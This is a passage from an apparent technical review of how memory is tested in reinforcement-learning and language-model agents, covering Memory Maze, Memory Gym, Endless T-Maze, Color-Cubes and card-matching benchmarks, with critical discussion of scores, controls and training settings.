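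Pasukonis and colleagues suggest that IMPALA did better in large mazes because it learns from reward and can ignore what is irrelevant to the task, while Dreamer is trained to remember as much as possible. Wayne and colleagues found the opposite with MERLIN, whose predictive training helped it remember. IMPALA and Dreamer also differed in other ways, and the settings for both were chosen in the 11 × 11 maze, so they may have suited one agent better than the other in larger mazes.

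### How well the controls isolate memory

The Memory Maze deals convincingly with one exploration problem, which is that an agent can't start learning from reward until it earns some by chance. Because the layouts are random, the agent sometimes starts close to the named object. It soon learns to walk to a target it can see, and can then improve by remembering where targets are. In Spot the Difference, by contrast, an agent had to cross a long corridor before it could earn any reward.

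But searching well within an episode still raises the score. Pasukonis and colleagues say that an agent without memory would take several times as long to reach each target, but they report no score for one. IMPALA scored 27.7 in the largest maze, an average of one target every 144 steps, and without a memoryless agent's score we can't tell how much of that came from good searching. Wiping a trained agent's state whenever it reached a target would provide this comparison.

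The human player's results show that memory helps. The player collected rewards slowly at first and faster later in the episode, and the slow phase lasted longer in larger mazes. However, the data come from one person, who played ten recorded episodes in each maze size. Pasukonis and colleagues don't report how the agents' reward rate changed during an episode, so we have to judge the agents' memory from their total scores.

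The oracle, an agent that receives the whole layout and takes the shortest path to each target, gives an upper bound on scores. It earned many more points than the 2022 agents, so the time limit and the controls allow much higher scores than theirs. Other players can't quite reach the bound because they have to find the objects first, but the researchers estimate that an efficient search would lose them only a few points. The human scored about 75% of the oracle's total in every maze size.

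The oracle doesn't control for perception, since it receives the layout directly instead of working it out from images. A better control would give an ordinary agent a map in addition to its normal view. If that agent still scored badly, the problem would be seeing or moving rather than remembering.

The agent that also learned to predict object positions provides stronger evidence that memory was limiting Dreamer's scores. It had the same memory network as the ordinary agent and received the same images during the test, differing only in that its training pushed it to keep the objects' positions in its state. This raised the score from 31.4 to 44.5 in the 11 × 11 maze and from 21.4 to 37.3 in the 13 × 13 maze. The ordinary agent evidently could have stored more useful information than it learned to. Some of the gain could still come from better perception, because the agent also had to predict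 the positions of objects in view. The later conference version of the paper leaves this agent out.

### Reading the maze from a model's state

Pasukonis and colleagues also tested memory without asking an agent to collect anything. They had a program walk toward random places in the smallest and largest mazes, and recorded 30,000 walks of 1,000 steps in each. They trained models to predict what the walker would see, then trained probes to read the layout of the walls and the objects' positions from the models' states. The probes could not change the models. The scores cover only the second half of each walk, when the walker has had time to see much of the maze.

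The table shows the share of squares that the probe correctly identified as wall or floor, and the probe's typical error for object positions. The conference version of *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* gives this error in grid squares.

| Model | Walls, 9 × 9 | Walls, 15 × 15 | Object error, 9 × 9 | Object error, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every maze | 80.8% | 78.3% | 4.9 | 8.0 |
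| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| Dreamer's world model | 89.0% | 80.0% | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Dreamer's world model, state carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Model trained directly on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.5 | 3.0 |

An accuracy of 80.5% in the large maze is only 2.2 points better than a fixed guess, which gets 78.3% because many squares are the same in every maze. For walls in the small maze, Dreamer's world model with its state carried over closed 63% of the gap between the image-only model and the model trained on the answers. In the large maze, it closed only 18% of the gap for walls and 38% for objects.

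Even a model with perfect memory might not score 100% in the large maze, because the walks there are only a quarter as long as a normal episode and the walker may have missed some rooms. The score of the model trained on the answers is therefore a more realistic ceiling, although a better network might exceed it.

The probe is a network with four hidden layers, because a linear probe could extract little. A powerful probe might work out the maze from almost any record of past images. To check this, the researchers trained one on the state of a model with random weights. That probe did only slightly better than the fixed guess, so the information must have come largely from what the trained model had learned to keep.

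An agent might still be unable to use what the models remember. The probe also receives the walker's true position and direction, which an agent has to work out for itself. And the models learned from recorded walks, so no policy had to use their memories to choose a route.

Other researchers have used the Memory Maze in this way to test video prediction. In *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (2025), a model watches a walk, then must predict the view at each step as the walker retraces the path to the start. In *On Memory* (2025), models process a sequence from a two-room maze, then must reproduce up to 50 steps of it from memory. Both experiments can show that a model remembers what a place looks like, but neither tests whether an agent can use that memory to reach an object.

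### Recall to Imagine

The 2022 scores are now well out of date. Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, replaced the recurrent network in Dreamer's third version with a state space model, which updates its memory by a linear rule:

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t

y_t = C x_t + D u_t

Here u_t is the input, x_t is the hidden state that passes from step to step, and y_t is the output. The matrices A, B, C and D are learned. Because the rule is linear, a computer can process many steps in parallel, which makes training on long sequences practical.

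The resulting agent, R2I (Recall to Imagine), trained on sequences of 1,024 steps, long enough to include several visits to the same object even in the largest maze. When the researchers shortened the sequences to 256, 128 and 64 steps, the scores fell each time. A sequence of 1,024 steps covers a whole episode in the 9 × 9 maze but only about a quarter of one in the 15 × 15 maze, which may be one reason R2I did much worse there.

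R2I beat the human in the three smaller mazes, with 127% of the human score in the smallest, but reached 60% in the largest. Its average over the four sizes was 102%, so Samsami and colleagues' description of its Memory Maze performance as superhuman is true on average but not in the largest maze.

### Learning the maze during the test

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) reports the best scores so far. Its agents continue training during the test. At the start of each episode, the program copies the agent's trained weights. After every step, it updates the copy using sequences from the current maze mixed with old training sequences. The world model adapts to this maze, and the policy practises in the updated model. The next episode starts from the original weights.

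The agent therefore stores new facts in its weights as well as its internal state. This is still within-episode memory, because nothing the agent learns about one test maze carries over to the next.

The extra training also gives the agent more computation, which might raise its score without improving its memory. Burchi and colleagues checked this in a simpler, two-dimensional version of the 15 × 15 maze by giving R2I the same number of updates but only old sequences. Its score barely changed, from 171.6 to 171.7. With sequences from the current episode included, it rose to 244.3, so the improvement depended on learning about the current maze.

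In the 3D maze, the benefit grew during the episode as the agent gathered more experience. By the end of 4,000 steps, R2I was earning rewards 53.7% faster than it did without the updates. This growth is better evidence of memory than a higher total reward alone, because an agent that had only become better at searching should have earned rewards faster from the start.

### Which sizes are at human level

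The table includes the original R2I results, the later runs by Burchi and colleagues, and their results for TWISTER, an agent with a transformer world model.

| Agent | Training steps | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 400 million | 26.5 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| TWISTER | 100 million | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I, 2026 runs | 100 million | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
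| R2I with learning during the test | 100 million | 32.3 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 29.3 |
| R2I, 2024 runs | Up to 400 million | 33.6 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 40.9 |
| R2I, 2026 runs | 400 million | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I with learning during the test | 400 million | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Human | | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

Agents now beat the human score in the 9 × 9, 11 × 11 and 13 × 13 mazes. In the 15 × 15 maze, the best agent reaches 80% of the human score. In the 13 × 13 maze, R2I's original lead of 2.6 points was smaller than the human average's standard error of 3.5, but the later score of 63.0 leaves a wider margin. All these comparisons rely on the same person's ten episodes.

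The newer agents receive the same kind of images as the 2022 agents, but the best ones trained for four times as long. After the original 100 million steps, R2I beats the human score only in the two smallest mazes, and only slightly in the 11 × 11 maze. In the largest maze it scores 20.3, not much more than IMPALA's 17.7 in 2022. After 400 million steps each, R2I scores 42.0 there and IMPALA 27.5, so longer training helped R2I much more.

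Learning during the test also requires extra resources. One episode in the largest maze takes about 39 minutes of computation, and the agent needs access to its old training data throughout. Comparing this agent with ordinary R2I is still useful for studying memory, but the two don't have equal resources.

The best agents now score within about a point of the oracle in the smallest maze, so it no longer distinguishes between them. *Memo* (2025) reports preliminary results for that size only, so they can't show how well its method would work with the longer delays and additional objects in larger mazes.

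### Information the policy can't use

Samsami and colleagues used R2I to test whether an agent can hold information that its policy fails to use. R2I's hidden state carries the memory forward, while its output feeds the networks that predict images and rewards. The researchers trained one policy that read the output, another that read the hidden state, and a third that read both. Each policy also received a description of the current image.

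In the Memory Maze, the policy that read only the output did worst, and its performance declined during training. When the researchers also trained the world model to predict the objects' positions from the output, all three policies performed about equally well. The first version of the world model probably kept useful information in the hidden state without passing enough of it to the output. A probe on the hidden state could have found that information even though the policy that read only the output had no access to it.

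Learning during the test can cause a similar problem. When Burchi and colleagues updated R2I's world model but not its policy, R2I scored 158.5 in the large 2D maze, lower than the 171.6 it scored with no updates. They think the updates changed how the world model represented the maze, so the unchanged policy could no longer use that representation.

The reward predictor can also limit how well an agent uses its memory. Agents like Dreamer train on experience imagined by their world model, so they learn to walk to a remembered object only if the model predicts a reward for getting there. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) gave the reward predictor access to the stored memory. In the 9 × 9 maze, this raised a measure of how well it predicted reaching remembered objects from 0.154 to 0.587. For visible objects, the measure rose less, from 0.482 to 0.679.

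This change also improved behaviour. In the 13 × 13 maze, the agent scored 11.17 after one million training steps, compared with 5.93 when it could use the memory only through its encoding of observations. Ordinary R2I scored 6.74 after three million steps, but R2I scored 9.36 when it received the same processed images and stored information as the new agent. The difference between 9.36 and 11.17 could be due to chance, so much of the new agent's lead over ordinary R2I may come from its inputs. These training runs are far too short for their scores to be compared with those after 400 million steps.

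A model that predicts images more accurately can still score lower. In the largest maze, after 100 million steps, the third version of Dreamer predicted images over 64 steps more accurately than R2I did, but it scored 6.0 points to R2I's 20.3. Samsami and colleagues found the same mismatch between two versions of Dreamer. Most of an image is walls and floor, so a model can predict it well without storing the next target's location.

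### The same task seen from above

The 2D version of the maze partly controls for perception. The agent sees the 3 × 3 squares around it from above, always from the same angle, and each move takes it to a neighbouring square, so it doesn't have to recognise a room from different directions or keep track of which way it is facing. The table gives scores in the 15 × 15 mazes as a share of the oracle's, with 100 million training steps for every agent.

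| Player | 3D maze | 2D maze |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, third version, state carried over | 7% | 15% |
| TWISTER | 26% | 23% |
| TWISTER with learning during the test | 36% | 77% |
| R2I | 23% | 55% |
| R2I with learning during the test | 33% | 78% |
| Human | 77% | 65% |

R2I did much better in the 2D maze, which suggests that part of its difficulty in 3D comes from recognising places and tracking its position. TWISTER did no better with the simpler view until it could also learn during the test, so perception can't have been its only problem. When they could learn during the test, both agents beat the human in the 2D maze.

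However, the 2D maze also shortens the time an agent has to remember each object. The oracle reaches a target every 13 steps there, compared with every 46 in 3D. A cleaner control would keep the 3D maze's walking speed and distances and replace only the camera image with a simple view from above.

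## Growing lists and outdated information: Memory Gym, Endless T-Maze and Color-Cubes

In the Memory Maze, the number of objects is fixed, and the walls and objects stay in place, so whatever the agent learns remains true until the episode ends. In Memory Gym's endless tasks, the agent instead has to remember more and more as it keeps succeeding. In Endless T-Maze and Color-Cubes, it has to replace facts that are no longer true.

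### A list of commands that keeps growing

Pleines and colleagues modelled their endless tasks on "I packed my bag", a game in which each player recites a list of items and adds one more. They argue that when several agents can all solve a task of fixed length, the task shows only which learned it fastest. If the list keeps growing, every agent eventually fails, and the point where it fails indicates how much it can remember.

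The Memory Gym task Mortar Mayhem has a finite and an endless version. In the finite version, the agent watches ten commands, then must carry them out in order. Each of the nine possible commands tells it to stay on its tile or move to a neighbouring one. A correct move earns 0.1 points, and the first mistake ends the episode.

The endless version starts with one command and adds another each time the agent completes the list. The program shows each command only once.

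| Round | New command | What the agent must do | Commands carried out so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | 1 |
| 2 | Up | Left, up | 3 |
| 3 | Stay | Left, up, stay | 6 |
| 4 | Up | Left, up, stay, up | 10 |

After n rounds, the agent has carried out n(n + 1)/2 commands. An agent that forgot the list would have a 1 in 9 chance of guessing each command.

The full task tests whether the agent can track how far through the list it is, as well as whether it can remember the commands. Pleines and colleagues examined this with a simplified version that keeps all ten commands in view. A memoryless agent still failed, but one that also received the number of the current step completed an average of 9.6 commands.

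### GRU and Transformer-XL

Pleines and colleagues compared a GRU agent with one based on Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its processed records of earlier steps and reads them through a sliding window. They trained five copies of each.

In the finite version of Mortar Mayhem, Transformer-XL did best, completing all ten commands, but only when it also learned to reconstruct its observations. Without this extra training, its five copies averaged between 1.3 and 5 commands, while the GRU copies averaged between 4.2 and 6.2.

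The agents' ranking reversed in the endless version. The GRU agent carried out an average of 115 commands at its best point in training, while Transformer-XL carried out only about 17, with or without reconstruction.

These totals count every repetition, as the episode lengths confirm. A finite episode with ten commands lasts 274 steps, with about 23 steps spent carrying out each command. The GRU agent's endless episodes lasted a little over 3,000 steps, enough for about 125 commands but far too few to reach a list of 115. A total of 115 corresponds to completing a list of about 14 commands, and a total of 17 to a list of five. The GRU agent's total was therefore almost seven times as high, but its list was nearly three times as long.

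With nine possible commands, a list of 14 contains about 44 bits, twice as much as the layout of the 16-card matching game. The GRU agent had managed at most 6.2 commands in the finite version, so that test greatly understated what this kind of agent can learn to remember. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the agent does better in the endless version because training starts with a single command and gets harder only as the agent improves, and because the agent can relearn each command from its own earlier moves.

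The GRU agent also outperformed the Transformer-XL agent in the other two endless tasks. In Endless Mystery Path, the agent follows an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it steps off, so it has to remember the route and its mistakes. The GRU agent reached 26 tiles on average, compared with 20 for Transformer-XL. In Endless Searing Spotlights, the agent moves through the dark, avoiding spotlights and collecting coins that are visible for only six frames. The GRU agent collected 23.9 coins, compared with 6.7 for Transformer-XL. A new coin appears only after the agent collects the last one, so the agent has to update a few facts rather than store a growing number of them.

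### Why the transformer fell behind

Pleines and colleagues were surprised by the reversal and tested several explanations in Endless Mortar Mayhem. The GRU agent had more weights than Transformer-XL (4.05 million against 2.8 million), but this did not cause the reversal, because a GRU agent reduced to 2.7 million weights still won easily.

The window was also long enough to cover the whole previous round at the point where Transformer-XL usually failed. It spanned 256 steps, and a round with five commands takes only about 124.

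Changes to its training helped more. The list lengths below are calculated from the average totals.

| Agent | Commands carried out | Longest list completed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 17 | 5 |
| With the current step number added to its memory search | 18 | 5 |
| With a learning rate that falls less during training | 25 | 6 |
| Also trained to predict the next tile it must reach | 36 | 8 |
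| With all three changes | 47 | 9 |
| GRU | 115 | 14 |

The network that learned to predict the next tile had the same memory as the original agent, so the original agent could have held more information than it learned to use. Pasukonis and colleagues found something similar in the Memory Maze when they trained Dreamer to predict the positions of objects.

Another possible cause was how Transformer-XL marks the time of each record. It used a scale of 2,048 steps in the endless tasks and 512 in the finite ones. When Pleines and colleagues used scales of 1,024 and 2,048 steps in finite Mortar Mayhem, the agent completed only one or two commands. But other ways of marking time did not clearly improve results in the endless version. Of the five copies with relative positions, one reached 56 commands and another only 16.

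The researchers didn't establish the cause. They did most of their tuning on the finite tasks and tried only a limited range of settings, so the results show that this version of Transformer-XL learned the endless tasks badly, not that transformers can't remember long lists.

### A new cue in every corridor

When a list grows, its earlier commands stay correct. Shchendrigin and colleagues designed Endless T-Maze to test the opposite case, in which the agent has to drop an old fact when a new one arrives. It joins single-cue T-mazes into a chain, and each corridor begins with a new cue that cancels the previous one.

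The agent observes three numbers. Two give the cue, (1, 0) for left or (0, 1) for right, and change to (0, 0) after the first step of the corridor. The third is the agent's position, scaled from 0 to 1. The agent gains 1 point for a correct turn, loses 1 for a wrong turn, and loses 0.01 for each other step. In the fixed setting, every corridor has the same length. In the varying setting, the program draws each length at random between 1 and a maximum of 5 or 10.

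An agent that remembers only the first cue can do worse than one that guesses. Suppose that the first cue is left and the next four are right, and that the episode continues after a wrong turn. Leaving out the small step costs, the rewards are:

| Corridor | Cue | Keeps the first cue | Uses the latest cue | Guesses, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | −1 | +1 | 0 |
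| 3 | Right | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | Right | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | Right | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | −3 | +5 | 0 |

A probe would find the first cue perfectly preserved in this agent's state, but remembering it leads the agent the wrong way four times.

This happens because the cue changes once and then stays the same. If the program draws every cue at random, an old cue is right half the time, so acting on it is no worse than guessing. In that case, an agent that keeps only the first cue completes n corridors with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, twice as often as a guesser. An agent without up-to-date information is still very unlikely to complete a long chain.

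### Which agents followed the new cues

Shchendrigin and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO for two million steps. Besides an LSTM agent and a memoryless one, they tested three with more recent designs:

- GTrXL is the modified transformer of Parisotto and colleagues, which matched MERLIN on DMLab-30.
- Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores past inputs as traces that fade at learned rates.
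- Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) stores a grid of numbers, and at each step it can weaken or strengthen every one of them separately.

The table shows the share of episodes in which each agent completed every corridor, for a maximum length of 10. Each agent trained and tested in the same setting. The guessing column assumes random cues.

| Corridor length | Corridors | Guessing | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | Memoryless |
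|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Always 10 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Always 10 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 1 to 10 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
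| 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The LSTM and FFM agents both did well with fixed corridors, but only the LSTM agent completed chains reliably when the corridors varied. Its score of 1.00 over ten corridors is very strong evidence that it replaced the old cue with the new one each time.

The other agents' failures are less clear evidence about whether they can replace old cues. FFM scored 0.00 on three varying corridors, although an agent that walked to each junction and turned at random would succeed about 13% of the time. FFM must have failed at something besides remembering the latest cue, such as reaching the junctions or turning at the right moment. The memoryless agent had the same trouble with a single varying corridor, scoring 0.24 when guessing would give 0.50.

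With corridors of 5 steps, GTrXL completed a single corridor only 50% of the time but a chain of ten 61% of the time. A guesser would complete ten corridors about once in 1,000 attempts, so GTrXL could learn to replace old cues with new ones. Shchendrigin and colleagues think it trains unreliably when rewards are rare, which could explain why it did so badly on the single corridor.

Counting only complete chains also hides partial success. In chains of three and five, GTrXL and SHM typically got through all but one corridor. An agent that passes four corridors in a row has usually followed several new cues, but it gets no credit if it misses the fifth.

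Shchendrigin and colleagues report the LSTM agent's score on five fixed corridors as 0.69 ± 0.31, where 0.31 is supposed to be the standard error over ten runs. But ten scores between 0 and 1 with this average can't have a standard error above about 0.15. Three runs scoring 1, 1 and 0.07 would give exactly 0.31. Either the figures come from fewer runs or they measure something else, so small differences in the table mean little.

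### Tests with other lengths and numbers of corridors

Shchendrigin and colleagues also tested the agents in settings they had not trained on. LSTM agents trained on chains of varying corridors succeeded completely with shorter corridors and with different numbers of corridors. Those trained on lengths up to 5 had partial success with lengths up to 10.

FFM agents trained on fixed corridors could handle longer and shorter chains, but only with the corridor length they were trained on. SHM and GTrXL handled shorter chains, GTrXL better than SHM. In one case GTrXL also generalized to a longer chain, scoring 0.38 on five corridors after training on three varying ones.

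Shchendrigin and colleagues rank the agents in the order LSTM, FFM, GTrXL, SHM and memoryless. An earlier version of their paper gives the same scores but ranks SHM above GTrXL, so the order of these two depends on how much weight each test gets.

### Whether learned forgetting explains the LSTM's success

Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the ranking to how each network forgets. An LSTM updates its stored numbers c by the rule

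c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number, g_t is the new content and i_t controls how much of it the network adds. The forget gate f_t takes values between 0 and 1 and depends on the current observation. An LSTM agent can therefore learn to set f_t near 0 when a new cue appears, which erases the old one, and near 1 for the rest of the corridor.

FFM's fading rates are also learned, but they stay the same whatever the agent observes. A simplified example shows why this could make varying corridors harder. Suppose the agent stores left as +1 and right as −1 in a single number, which shrinks by a factor γ at every step. If cues arrive b steps apart, the latest cue always outweighs all the earlier ones together only if

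γᵇ + γ²ᵇ + γ³ᵇ + … ≤ 1, which means γᵇ ≤ 1/2

γ can be as high as 0.93 when cues are ten steps apart, but no higher than 0.71 when they are two steps apart. At 0.71, a cue has only 3% of its strength left after ten steps. A single rate therefore works well for corridors of equal length but not for a mixture of short and long ones. FFM has many traces with different rates and may be able to combine them, but its scores fit this pattern.

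Some fading still seems to help an agent learn, based on an ablation in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory* (2023) that removed it on the POPGym tasks.

The explanation doesn't fit SHM. Shchendrigin and colleagues describe it as lacking an explicit way to forget, but Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, designed it to erase memories that the agent no longer needs. Its rule is

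M_t = M_{t−1} ⊙ C_t + U_t

where M is the grid of stored numbers and U_t is the new content. C_t depends on the current input, and its values range from 0 to 2, so a value near 0 erases a stored number much as an LSTM's forget gate does. In a task where the agent sees a colour, collects apples and later has to find a door of that colour, Le and colleagues showed examples of SHM keeping some entries while erasing others.

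SHM had also done well on POPGym's Repeat Previous, where the agent must constantly replace stored values because each becomes useless once the agent has output it. At the Medium level, SHM scored 0.48, compared with −0.24 for FFM and −0.35 for a GRU. Le and colleagues trained SHM for 15 million steps, more than seven times as many as Shchendrigin and colleagues did, so its poor results in Endless T-Maze may reflect too little training.

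In an ablation, Shchendrigin and colleagues compared the LSTM with a GRU and a simple recurrent network without gates. The simple network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU handled different numbers of corridors and, to some extent, different lengths, but the LSTM did best on new lengths. They conclude that gates are important for replacing information and that the LSTM's advantage over the GRU comes from its adaptive forgetting.

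The first conclusion is reasonable, although gates also make it easier to learn to retain a cue. The second is doubtful because a GRU's update gate can also replace old content in response to a new observation. The three networks differ in several ways, and this comparison used only fixed corridors, where forgetting at a constant rate works well. A cleaner ablation would hold the LSTM's forget gate at 1, leave everything else unchanged, and test the agent in varying corridors.

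### Differences in training

Size can't explain the LSTM agent's lead, since it had 128 units while GTrXL had four layers with a width of 512. But their training settings differed greatly. The update counts below are calculated from the settings that Shchendrigin and colleagues list.

| Agent | Steps collected before each round of training | Weight updates in two million steps, approximately | Starting learning rate | Starting exploration bonus |
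|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2,048 | 39,000 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| GTrXL | 16,384 | 2,900 | 0.000275 | 0.001 |
| FFM and SHM | 65,536 | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| Memoryless | 65,536 | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

The LSTM agent's weights changed about 27 times as often as those of the FFM and SHM agents, and its learning rate was six times as high. Its exploration bonus, a reward for trying varied actions, was 100 times as large. Shchendrigin and colleagues tuned each agent separately, and different networks may need different settings. Even so, settings this far apart could easily affect how well an agent learns in two million steps.

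The memoryless agent's scores suggest that they did matter. In a single varying corridor, it could score 0.50 by walking to the junction and turning either way, yet it scored 0.24 to 0.26. It had the same learning rate, batch size and exploration bonus as FFM and SHM, so agents with these settings may not have reliably learned even to walk to the junction. Training a memoryless agent with the LSTM agent's settings would test this. If it reached 0.50, the other agents' low scores would be weak evidence about their memories.

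The LSTM agent's success is therefore good evidence that it can replace one cue with another, but the comparison doesn't establish that its forget gate made it better than the other agents.

### Cubes that teleport

Color-Cubes requires the agent to update a small map. The agent walks normally while the objects teleport, whereas in the mazes described earlier the program teleports the agent and leaves the goal in place.

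At the two higher levels, three cubes of different colours stand on a 5 × 5 grid. The program shows the agent its own position, the position and colour of every cube, and the colour of the target, then hides the cubes. The agent earns 1 point for walking to the target and interacting with it, and gets a small penalty for moving away from it. After each success, the collected cube moves to a random empty cell, and the program gives a new target and shows all the cubes again. An episode has three targets.

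On every step without a success, there is a 30% chance that a cube other than the target jumps to a new cell. The agent learns about the jump through an update, whose content depends on the level:

- Trivial has one cube and one target, so nothing changes before the agent reaches it.
- Medium shows the positions and colours of all the cubes after a jump.
- Extreme shows only the positions after a jump, so the agent has to work out which cube moved.

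Suppose the red cube is at (1, 1), the blue one at (4, 2) and the green one at (3, 5). In Extreme, an update shows cubes at (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 5). Only (4, 2) has become empty, so the blue cube must have moved to (2, 4).

If the agent later has to find the blue cube and relies on its old position, it goes to an empty cell and fails. An agent that picked one of the 25 cells at random would succeed 4% of the time, and one that remembered the three current positions but not their colours would succeed a third of the time. Unlike an old cue in a chain of random cues, the old position of a cube that has moved is wrong unless the cube jumps back.

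At the Trivial level, the FFM, SHM and GTrXL agents succeeded in every episode, the LSTM agent in 52% of them and the memoryless agent in none. At Medium and Extreme, no agent completed any episodes.

The LSTM agent did best in Endless T-Maze but worst among the agents with memory at the Trivial level, so the ranking depends on the task. This result doesn't contradict the forgetting explanation, because the Trivial level doesn't require the agent to replace anything in memory.

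Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that all the agents failed at Medium and Extreme because simply forgetting information doesn't help there. They say the agent must record every jump to find later targets. But by their description of the rules, the program shows every cube's position and colour whenever it gives the agent a new target, and the target cube then stays still until the agent collects it. So the agent needs to remember only the current target's cell, and replace it when the target changes. In Medium, it also gets a full update about every three steps.

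Memory alone is therefore unlikely to explain the zeros. The agents may never have learned to pick out the right cube from three and walk to it. A version that shows all the cubes at every step, like the fully observable games of Wang and colleagues, would test this. If the agents still scored zero, we could not use Medium to judge their ability to update a memory. The scoring also counts an agent that reaches two of the three targets as a failure. Counting the targets reached in each episode would help, because an agent that often found the first target but rarely the second might be failing to replace its old information.

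## Language-model agents with and without their memory

A language model is a network, usually a transformer, that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A program can turn the model into an agent by describing the situation to it, carrying out the action it writes, and adding the result to its input. The model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can use what it learned earlier in a task only if its input includes that information as text or images. The model can read only a limited amount at a time. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

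A language-model agent can reread its history as long as all of it fits in the context window, like the transformers that solved 1,500-step T-mazes. Once the history outgrows the window, or a new conversation begins, the agent depends on whatever memory the designer has added, such as a running summary, saved notes or a full log with a search tool. An experimenter can remove any of these without changing the model, much as they can wipe a recurrent agent's state without changing its weights.

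Most of the agents below use ready-made models without training them on the task. The exceptions are the agents in the log-search experiment, which trained by reinforcement learning on similar tasks, and one puzzle solver that learned by imitating a stronger model.

### Matching 144 cards

In *EvoViM*, Cao, Ju and Zhang (2026) used a 12 × 12 version of the card-matching game to test three models that read both images and text. The 72 pairs of cards show patterns of coloured noise. The player turns over two cards at a time and has 360 flips.

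At every step, the program starts a new conversation that gives the model the current board but none of its earlier moves. Any information about cards that have turned face down again must come from a separate memory. The table shows the average share of pairs cleared on five boards.

| Memory | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Running text summary | 8.6% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
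| Hand-designed text notes | 0.8% | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Hand-designed image store | 2.8% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Text-note program, revised by the model | 13.6% | 63.6% | 13.3% |
| Image program, revised by the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the model rewrote the code of its memory program between practice games, in three rounds on two practice boards. Its weights never changed, and it started each test board with an empty memory.

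A player choosing at random would make 180 attempts, each with about a 1 in 143 chance of success, and clear about 1.3 pairs, or 1.7%. The models without memory did worse. They turned over only 15 to 17 different cards per game because, with no record of their earlier choices, they kept choosing the same ones. Some of the benefit of memory in this game therefore comes from knowing which cards are still unseen.

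Limited exploration can't explain every low score, though. With a running summary, Qwen3.8-27B saw an average of 134 of the 144 cards but cleared only 0.8% of the pairs. The summary didn't let it match the cards it had seen.

Noise patterns are hard to describe in words. Claude Haiku 5.5's text program described each card as a 4 × 4 grid of colour words, and descriptions of two identical cards agreed on fewer than half of the cells on average. When the program reported a strong match, the flip completed a pair less than half the time. The image programs compared pixels instead, which is easy here because the two cards of a pair look exactly alike. An exact comparison would have failed in the pictured game that Wayne and colleagues gave their agents, because the characters were rotated and shifted.

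Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a similar weakness with three adapted neuropsychological tests, one of which requires remembering places during a search. Models did well on the text versions of the tests and worse on the image versions.

The scores of 100% reflect the combined performance of Qwen3.8-27B and its program. During the game, the program stored the card information and suggested every flip, and the model followed every suggestion. The model had written the program without being told which details of the cards to keep.

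GPT-6.1 Sol's program reported a known match only when the model queried it. The model missed 49 chances to complete a known pair, and in 48 of those cases it had not queried the program. It still cleared every board because the flip limit is generous. A player with perfect memory needs at most 288 flips: 144 to see every card once and another 144 to turn over both cards of each pair again. The number of flips used is therefore a stricter measure than the number of pairs cleared. Qwen3.8-27B, which explored row by row, used the same number of flips on every board as a perfect-memory player searching in that order.

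### Card games with the past in view

Cao and colleagues took the card game from RNG-Bench, which Ding, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Beyond the Current Observation* (2026). An episode can fill about 128,000 tokens and include about 350 images. A model that receives the whole transcript doesn't have to store anything, because the program has already stored it. The model has to find the earlier picture that matches the current one, work out where it was, and choose that card.

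When the whole record fits in the model's context window, the task tests what Cherepanov and colleagues call short-term memory. A low score may mean that the model failed to recognise a picture, overlooked it among hundreds of others, or found it and made a poor move, but it can't result from lost information. A high score shows that the model can use a long record, but not that it could manage once the record outgrew the window. RNG-Bench's "memory gap" measure is meant to separate forgetting from poor decisions.

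An experimenter could also have the model play the same deals twice, once with the full record and once with only the last few moves in view. The difference in performance would show how much the model gained from the older pictures.

### Facts from earlier sessions

In office work, a useful fact may come up days before anyone needs it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a test built around such facts. The agent works through four to six sessions with a simulated user, with tools for jobs such as issuing refunds, changing software settings and booking meetings. The sessions are called episodes, but the agent's memory carries over from one to the next.

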